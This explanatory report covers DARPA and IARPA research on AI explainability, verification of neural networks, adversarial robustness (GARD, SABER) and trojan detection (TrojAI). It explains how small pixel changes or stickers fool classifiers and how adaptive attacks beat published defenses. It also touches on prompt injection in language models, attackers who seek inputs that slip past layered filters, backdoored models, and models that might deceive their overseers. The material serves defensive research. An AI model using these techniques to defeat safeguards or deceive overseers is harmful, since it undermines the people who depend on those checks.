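Adebayo and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether saliency maps describe the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change a great deal. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared those maps with the originals. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods they tried fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which produces unusually crisp pictures, among the failures. Such maps fooled people because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird", but an edge detector would draw much the same outline without using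 any information from the model.

This criticism applies more to some of the program's methods than others. Raytheon BBN's team used Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that passed. Oregon State made its maps by changing objects in the game and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed, so a network with random weights would give a different map. The result can also depend on how the maps are compared, since some pairs that looked alike to the eye differed by numerical measures. Researchers have since used the test in their own work. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still mislead the person reading it.

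Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to explaining black boxes at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she reprinted DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability and called it fictional. Her main argument was that a simple explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, while one that didn't would be wrong in some cases, and the user couldn't tell which. Rudin also pointed out that simple models often do as well as complex ones on data with meaningful columns. A few rules about age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

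Rudin was right about the chart, and the program's leaders reported in 2021 that explainability can sometimes improve performance. They had also funded readable models from the start. Her advice is much harder to follow for images and language, where no readable model performs as well as a large neural network, so the practical choice is between an imperfect explanation and none.

The third objection concerns trust. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. Turek's slides report that the advice also made the car safer. This matters because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and people's trust often doesn't match how reliable a system is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept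 an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In a question-answering experiment with 136 people, those who put more trust in the AI and its explanations tended to perform worse.

That seems to contradict Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Both can be true if the outcome depends on what the user knows. Someone who can check an explanation may spot the mistake in it, but a plausible reason makes a wrong answer more convincing to someone who can't. In Oregon State's procedure, people commit to their own prediction before they see the agent's choice. This might help, but the team did not test it separately.

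### The link to today's interpretability research

Researchers who study the internals of models today mostly want to know what a model is computing, whether or not the answer would make sense to an ordinary user. The program's clearest contribution to their work was helping to fund MIT's follow-up to network dissection, a method that built on MIT research from 2015 and first appeared in April 2017, a month before the program began. *GAN Dissection* (2018), by David Bau and colleagues, credits XAI in its acknowledgments. Bau's group labeled neurons in networks that generate images and then switched some of them off. When they switched off the "tree" neurons, trees disappeared from the pictures. This is much better evidence than an overlap between where the neurons are active and where the trees are, because it shows that the neurons help cause the trees to appear.

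Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They garbled the part of a prompt that named a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the model's internal activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. By editing weights at that location in the model, they could make it place the tower in Rome. The acknowledgments list an XAI grant and one from the foundation Open Philanthropy for AI alignment. MIT's researchers had other funders, so they might have done much of this work without DARPA.

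Other important research developed outside the program. Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, traced small circuits of connected neurons in image models, and Olah later led similar work on language models at Anthropic. Anthropic and several small independent groups also developed sparse autoencoders for language models. These tools represent a model's activity as a much larger set of features, which are usually easier to name than single neurons.

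Many of these researchers worry that a capable model might deceive the people who oversee it, and they hope to catch this by examining its internals. XAI's leaders were instead thinking of an analyst or a drone operator using a fallible machine, and they did not ask their teams to study systems that deliberately give false explanations of themselves. In 2021 they wrote that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

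Interpretability researchers can now partly follow a large language model's reasoning. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders after a simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests. DARPA returned to the subject in 2026, when it made understanding advanced models one of the aims of AI Forge.

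## Can a system that learns be proved safe?

Engineers can prove useful facts about some neural networks. Proving that a whole vehicle is safe is much harder, because the proof also needs an exact definition of "safe" and a mathematical description of whatever the vehicle's sensors might detect. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in August 2017, worked on both problems. Work on Explainable AI had started three months earlier. An explanation may help an operator catch a mistake as it happens, whereas Assured Autonomy sought evidence that a vehicle wouldn't make dangerous mistakes.

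Such evidence could come from driving the vehicle until its accident rate is clearly no worse than a human driver's. DARPA's launch briefing, by program manager Sandeep Neema, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. DARPA (2017) added that simulation reduces the number of physical trials but gives little confidence about rare disasters.

Neema therefore asked for continual assurance, in which software rechecks the safety argument while the vehicle is in use. Under the illustrative targets in his briefing, by the end of the program a method would handle vehicles with four to six learned components and need a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials.

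### Proving things about a neural network

Neural-network verification tries to prove a statement about every input in some range, including all the inputs that nobody tested. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

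Suppose y sets a steering angle and engineers need to know that it never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. Since y is the first output minus the second, it is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. In fact, y cannot reach 2, because the first unit outputs 2 only when x = 2, and the second outputs 0 only when x is 1 or less.

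Splitting the problem according to whether the second unit is active removes the slack:

- If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, the second unit outputs x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Each case is now a straight line, and together they give the true range, 0 to 1. The steering angle never exceeds 1.5.

The first unit needed no split because x is never negative, which keeps the unit on. In a larger network, many units could be on or off. Each such unit can double the number of cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ, and 300 could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

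Verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing quick bounds first, splitting only where the bounds are too loose, and dropping a case as soon as its bounds settle the question. This often works well, but no known method is fast on every network, because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 such puzzles that tests whether verifiers give the right answer.

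### Simulation, monitors and assurance cases

Assured Autonomy also funded tools that search for failures in simulation. An engineer states a requirement, and the tool varies conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's position, looking for a run that violates the requirement. A failure found this way is definite, at least in the simulator, but finding none is weaker evidence that the system is safe. If 4,000 randomly chosen runs all succeed, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300, which could still mean a failure every day at a busy airport. That figure also assumes that the simulator produces the same conditions as the real world, about as often.

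Once the vehicle is in use, a runtime monitor checks for scenes that look too unlike the training data. When it detects one, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers can analyze completely, such as one that only brakes. The learned component then doesn't always have to be right, but the monitor has to detect when it might be wrong. A more sensitive monitor catches more unfamiliar scenes but also stops the vehicle unnecessarily more often. The network may also make a mistake in a familiar scene, which wouldn't trigger the monitor. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight needs another fallback.

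An assurance case combines all this evidence into one argument. DARPA wanted software that could re-evaluate the argument while the vehicle was running, so much of the evidence was to be conditional, valid only while certain assumptions held. For example, an aircraft's assurance case might include tests showing that its network finds the runway's centerline in daylight. At dusk those tests would no longer count, and the aircraft might slow down or call for a human. It is less clear how to quantify the remaining confidence. Two sets of tests run on the same simulator, for instance, provide weaker evidence than two independent sets, because an error in the simulator would affect both.

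### Trials in the air, on land and under water

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described three demonstrations from the program's first 18 months. In the air demonstration, which took place on the ground, the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing on a small test aircraft that taxied by itself. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace's team also simulated a defect in the learned component, and its monitor intervened to keep the system safe.

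On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL's network sorted the points from a laser scanner into ground and obstacles, and the team had computer-checked proofs of some of the network's properties. The vehicle followed a planned path and avoided obstacles. HRL had also used its tools to predict situations in which an AI system would misbehave, and simulations confirmed the predictions.

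In the underwater trial, a Northrop Grumman vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania supplied the learned component and the assurance tools. DARPA reported that the vehicle used much less time and energy, and completed in one mission work that would usually take several. These performance gains are little evidence that the vehicle is safe.

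DARPA gave no failure rates for any of the three. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Detailed numbers are available for one system, an experimental Boeing program called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle it is pointing, which a conventional controller then uses to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

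Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. The team was from Berkeley and Boeing, but Boeing initially did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they couldn't guess where the gaps in the training data were. The researchers varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position, then let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the centerline, they relaxed the requirement so that it had to come within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

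In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met even this weaker requirement only 55.2 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. The researchers traced many of the failures to specific causes:

- In the dim light of early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centerline.
- About 1,450 meters along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings, the aircraft veered off completely.
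- On cloudless afternoons its performance was erratic. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

They also reran the failed cases with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

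The team then retrained the network on the same number of images as before, but drawn from the full variety of simulated conditions.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the relaxed requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

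The first two retrained versions no longer had trouble with the time of day or the clouds. The last version did much better at the intersection, though the aircraft still typically strayed by several meters there. It did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway. But when the team further trained the second version in the table on additional intersection images, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent.

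Some of the improvement probably came from training the new networks on the same range of simulated conditions used to test them. Real cameras and runways might produce conditions that the simulations did not include. Fremont and colleagues described TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and wrote that a 14 percent failure rate was "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system".

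### What a proof would leave out

Suppose Boeing wanted a proof instead of these tests. Engineers can analyze the steering controller with established methods, and they can easily write the 1.5-meter requirement as a formula. The camera is the difficulty, because engineers would have to define which images the network might receive, and nobody has a formula for every possible picture of a runway. A verifier can sometimes prove that the network's answer stays almost the same when every pixel in a photograph changes slightly, but that proof doesn't cover shadows, which change some pixels a great deal.

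One way around this is to train a second network to draw the runway. A test problem in the 2026 verification competition does this for a taxiing aircraft. The drawing network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It is joined to the controller to form a single network with only four inputs, and a verifier can cover every combination of them within a range. But the proof then applies only to images that the second network can draw. If that network never learned to draw the aircraft's shadow, the proof would be valid but the aircraft might still leave the runway when its shadow is visible. Britain's Safeguarded AI program, which also aims for proofs based on a model of the world, faces the same difficulty.

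The definition of "safe" can be just as incomplete. An aircraft that hits a parked fuel truck while following the centerline has still met Boeing's requirement. Engineers can add a rule about obstacles, but they must then decide what counts as an obstacle and when avoiding one justifies leaving the centerline. For a car in city traffic, the list of such decisions would be very long, and a proof can't reveal that one is missing.

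I would be wrong to conclude that proofs are useless.

The program combined proofs with monitors because a proof replaces vague doubt about the network with a written list of assumptions, and a monitor can check some of those assumptions while the vehicle is moving.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence comes from the yearly competition, which *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists as one of the program's results. One of its standard tests is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each run.

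That year's winning verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million, in an image classifier. Some of the problems for that classifier were easier because they let only a single pixel change. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers had kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

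A good verifier can still run out of time on difficult problems. In a separate run of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers, the eventual winner failed to settle 5 percent of the problems within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, the share was 14 percent.

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. The fourth-placed entry gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on record, although two researchers had built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which the computer running the network does not use. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

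Safety proofs do not yet cover whole language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with models of up to about 2 billion parameters, but had to check them one layer at a time. They proved a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder's copy of a layer's activity can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms, which is a much narrower result than safety. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved bounds on attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

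Checking every possible text is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, and concludes that practical proofs need a more structured set of inputs. Even then, someone would have to write a formula for a requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon".

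### ANSR, AI Quantified and CLARA

DARPA's later programs try to make the systems themselves easier to verify, or settle for a different kind of guarantee. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems are opaque and fragile, while rule-based systems can be assured but handle real-world uncertainty poorly. In a reconnaissance drone, for instance, a network might identify vehicles and buildings while rules keep the drone out of forbidden airspace.

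DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams and a plan to move from computer games to a live, fully autonomous reconnaissance mission, with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory as the tester. There is little evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods works at that scale. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a description of one team's project, acknowledges that nobody had yet substantiated the claimed advantages in "convincing, scaled examples". Vanderbilt's contract has also supported work on the verification competition, so ANSR has at least helped sustain that research.

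AI Quantified (AIQ) is about predicting what a model can do. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, said in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 conference talk, that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Statistics does offer a guarantee when the questions a model gets in use come from the same pool as the test questions, but they rarely do. DARPA's *AIQ* notes that a model may answer differently after a simple rewording.

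AIQ therefore pays some teams to develop theories that predict a model's results and others to check the predictions. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to check them on full-scale models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record claims about a system and the conditions under which they apply. The cards are a sensible way to organize tests, but they don't yet provide a guarantee about any model.

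CLARA, the newest of the three, returns to combining learning with logic. DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes the common practice of tacking a reasoning component onto a language model, and proposes to build the two together. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the program manager's briefing for bidders, points to an existing system called DeepProbLog. In a standard example, a neural network looks at two handwritten digits and gives a probability for each possible reading, p₁(a) for the first and p₂(b) for the second. A logical rule then adds the digits:

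P(total = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s.

Training needs only the correct totals, because the error in the total passes back through the addition rule and corrects how the network reads the digits. A person can inspect that rule, but the network that reads the digits is as opaque as any other.

The number of probabilities such systems need can grow exponentially with the number of statements they handle. Describing every combination of 600 true-or-false statements takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, but 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 are enough if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten. CLARA's teams have to find structure of this kind so that computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Their systems must also be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones. DARPA (2026) expected the two-year program to start on June 22, 2026,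 so it is too early for results.

Grosof's briefing gives an example of a rule the military might want to build in: a weapons system should not choose a target too close to a school bus. Logic can prove that the system applies this rule every time it detects a school bus, but detecting the bus still depends on the neural network.

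## Can AI models be made to resist deliberate deception?

Researchers can train a model to resist one well-defined kind of attack, with some drawbacks, but nobody has found a defense that works against attackers in general. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, by then a deputy director of the DARPA office that funds this research, said an attacker could design a sticker that makes an algorithm "misclassify that tank as a school bus". This matters to the military because a weapons system that correctly followed a rule against attacking school buses would then not attack the tank.

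DARPA has funded two programs on attacks that try to deceive AI models. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) ran from 2019 to 2024 and tried to develop better defenses and better ways to test them. SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, uses a team of attackers to test whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work on military vehicles and drones in the field.

### Why tiny changes can fool a model

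The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the model labels the image "tank" when the score is above zero. Each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants to hide a tank darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the rest by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10. A photograph that scored 8 now scores −2, and a person would probably see no difference.

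Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.1, a hundredth as much, because most of its effects on the score cancel out. A model can therefore do well on thousands of noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over such short distances. The attacker can use the same sensitivities that a saliency map displays to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

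### Training on the worst case

The best-known defense, adversarial training, shows the model attacked images while it learns. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the model's average error, or loss L, as small as possible. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where the average runs over training images x with correct labels y. The inner part finds the most damaging change δ within the permitted size ε. The outer part adjusts the model to do well in spite of it.

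The worst change is easy to calculate for the linear model, but there is no formula for a deep network, so the training software has to search for the change in small steps each time it uses an image. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, used thirty steps per image to train a model that finds objects in photographs. One pass through a standard set of everyday scenes took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so the ten passes they ran would have taken about thirteen days.

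Adversarial training also makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose that each pixel is on average 0.008 brighter in pictures of tanks than in other pictures. Thousands of such faint clues can add up to a reliable answer, but an attacker who can change every pixel's brightness by 0.01 can reverse them all. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore these clues, which makes it safer under attack but leaves it with less information for classifying ordinary images.

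The protection also covers only the kind of change assumed in training, which may not include stickers. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for proposals, treated this as a more serious weakness than the slow training.

### GARD's targets and one defense

Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who designed GARD, wanted defenses against whole categories of attack. She left DARPA unexpectedly, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor from Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said the program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defenses, while companies and nonprofits such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams.

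Unlike Explainable AI, GARD began with numerical targets. Let N be a model's normal accuracy, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, M its accuracy under attack with a GARD defense, and B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense such as adversarial training. The call defined two scores:

- share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)
- improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

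Defenses had to recover more than 30 percent of the lost accuracy after one year and more than 95 percent by the end of the program. They also had to recover 3 times as much as the existing defense for images and 100 times as much for sound and video. These two targets don't fit together well. If adversarial training already recovers 40 percent of the lost accuracy, even a perfect defense recovers only 2.5 times as much, so teams could reach 3 times only on problems where the existing defense was poor.

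Liu and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, used two of GARD's shared tools to test a defense against patches, small areas of an image in which the attacker can change the pixels freely. Their software first marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. An attacker might fool this step too, so a second step blacks out every square that roughly matches the marks. If the marks are accurate enough, the blacked-out area is certain to cover the whole patch. The object detector then examines the rest of the image.

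On 1,000 everyday photographs, the undefended detector scored 49.0 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it finds and labels objects. A 100-by-100-pixel patch cut the score to 14.4, and the defense raised it to 45.0. By GARD's first formula, the defense recovered 88 percent of the loss (30.6 of 34.6 points), which is above the program's second-phase target of 70 percent but below its final target. The comparison is loose because DARPA set those targets for its own test scenarios. The defense did not lower the score on clean images, and Liu and colleagues reported that it also did well against attacks designed with the defense in mind.

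They also tested it on photographs of printed patches, where it cut the attackers' success rate from 7.97 percent to 2.17 percent. Even with no defense, more than nine in ten of the printed attacks failed.

### How much can anyone guarantee?

GARD also paid for theory. Some of it concerned randomized smoothing, a method that gives a mathematical guarantee for almost any classifier, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) credits the program. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most common answer. A small change to the original shifts the odds only slightly, so an answer that is well ahead stays ahead. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no attack can change the answer while its total size is below

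r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, r is about 0.64.

The guarantee weakens when an attacker can change every pixel a little, as in the linear example. For an image made of d numbers, it then covers a change of only r/√d to each number. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 color pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the guarantee covers a change of about three of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, it covers less than half a step, which is no protection in practice.

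*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that other kinds of noise can't avoid this limit. In the same example, no noise of equal strength, applied independently to each pixel, can guarantee even one full step. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but also obscure the picture. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) eases a related limit, on the total size of a change, by adding the noise in a space with fewer dimensions.

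### Attackers who adapt

Most defenses come with no guarantee, so people can judge them only by testing, which the field did poorly. Typically, researchers proposed a defense, tested it against some well-known attacks and reported that the attacks failed. Others then studied the defense and defeated it with an attack designed for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks of this kind that defeated thirteen published defenses.

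A defense can look strong simply because it disrupts the attack software's search. For example, a defense might round every pixel value before the image reaches the model. Attack software usually looks for the most damaging change to an image by following the slope of the model's error, and rounding makes that slope zero almost everywhere. The search fails even though images that cause errors still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can adjust for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls testing with attacks that aren't adapted to the defense "of very limited utility".

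Average accuracy under a single attack can also overstate a model's robustness. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the model is 50 percent accurate against either attack alone, but zero percent accurate against an attacker who picks the better attack for each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends reporting the worst result for each image.

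GARD's shared tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public, were meant to make good testing easier. The main one, Armory, tests a defense against known attacks in set scenarios and lets researchers vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD expanded. MITRE supplied the photographs of printed patches that Liu and colleagues used. Google Research contributed a set of deliberately broken defenses, each based on a common idea, so researchers could practice finding the flaw.

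However, a library of known attacks isn't enough, since someone still has to design an attack that suits each new defense. GARD's rules made this harder, because the 2019 call required teams to rely on published attacks and barred them from inventing new ones, although the evaluators could adapt published attacks to their scenarios. Google's broken defenses may have been the most useful part of the package, because people could use them to learn how to design attacks for a particular defense, a skill the software couldn't supply.

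### Did GARD fail?

DARPA's GARD program fell short of its original ambition. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Siegelmann said that machine learning must be made "incapable of being deceived". Four years later, Draper did not expect any single defense to stay perfect forever. He also said that practice had run ahead of theory, and that the field had no equivalent of cryptography's key length, which indicates how much security a user is getting. Turek said at the 2024 event that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office, but he gave no scores against the program's targets.

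Draper defended the program more on the grounds of measurement. Every defense gives up some accuracy for some robustness, he argued, and nobody can set sensible AI policy without knowing how much of each. That is a more convincing account of what GARD achieved, although before its teams started work, researchers had already explained why tests must adapt. The program turned this advice into free software, data and exercises, and paid many groups to use them. These tools are useful, but they are less than a new science of robustness, and their value depends on people continuing to maintain and use them.

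### SABER and the battlefield

GARD's call also ruled out attacks on military systems, so the program could not show how much this work mattered to an army. In most experiments, researchers control the lighting and the camera and know exactly how the model works. An enemy has fewer advantages. A military vehicle moves, often carries radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, and may pass a sticker at the wrong angle. But an enemy can attack much more than the model. SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the surroundings, the sensors and the data links are all vulnerable.

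SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lays out a 24-month plan with two nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and to make a drone fail its mission in the second.

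The program scores the red team by

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C),

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, T and C are also 0.5, and the weights are equal, then R = 2. The plan is for R to rise 40 percent between the first experiment and the last. But the team could manage that by cutting T and C to about 0.29 while the vehicle lost no more speed than before. The figure that answers SABER's question is P on its own, and Bastian's plan sets no level at which the damage would count as serious.

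By December 2026, the public record of SABER contained plans and contracts but no exercise results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. Lockheed Martin won an award worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks. If the 24 months began in February, the first exercise would run until about February 2027. Outsiders may never see the most important findings because Bastian's plan classifies part of the work.

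### Image and language models in 2026

Adversarial training and guarantees against small changes both work for image models within limits, but neither protects a battlefield camera from everything an enemy might try. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, warns that testing a model only under normal conditions "provides no evidence" about how it will behave once an adversary is present.

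Language models are harder to defend in one respect, because an attacker who types instructions to a chatbot, or hides them in a web page it will read, can use any words. With images, researchers can set a limit ε on the changes and train against every change within it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits SABER's exercises to "discriminative AI", meaning systems that classify or detect things, which leaves out language models, but AI Forge includes work on the robustness of more advanced models.

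Language model researchers have faced the same testing problem as GARD. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which is about protecting Google's models from hidden instructions, criticizes the many studies that test defenses only against attacks that don't adapt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that defenses that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimized against them.

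Developers often respond by combining several safeguards. This helps more when the safeguards' mistakes overlap less. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks. An attacker who knows about both filters will look for attacks that both miss.

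## Can a hidden backdoor in an AI model be found?

Inspectors can often find a hidden backdoor, or trojan, if the model is fairly small and they have similar models to compare it with. Researchers in IARPA's TrojAI program built detectors that picked out most of the trojaned image classifiers, text classifiers and malware filters in blind tests. They did not find a method that works on every kind of model, or a dependable way to remove a trojan from a language model. The attackers TrojAI studied tamper with a model before its owner starts using it, unlike those GARD studied.

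IARPA presented the program to prospective bidders in February 2019. It wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans" before anyone deployed a model. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency originally planned a two-year effort. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover more kinds of models and to have teams repair trojaned models as well as find them.

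The program manager, Kristopher Reese, said in 2024 that his teams were proving this was "not an unsolvable problem". But the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes large language models as a security crisis that makes the older detection methods obsolete.

### A blind test for detectors

TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from a stranger and can't see how the stranger trained it. A detector examines the model, sometimes testing it on a few ordinary inputs, and returns the probability that it contains a trojan.

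The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners ran the tests in rounds. For each round, they chose a task, such as recognizing traffic signs, trained a set of models to do it, and planted trojans in about half of them. They gave the teams some of these models to develop their detectors on, told them which ones had trojans, and kept the rest hidden for testing. They built 19,264 models over the whole program.

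Teams submitted each detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on machines cut off from the internet. Teams were not given the test models because IARPA wanted detection to be automatic, and people could have studied each model by hand. Outsiders could also enter, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The testers also reduced the number of practice models they provided, from 1,000 in the first round in June 2020 to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024.

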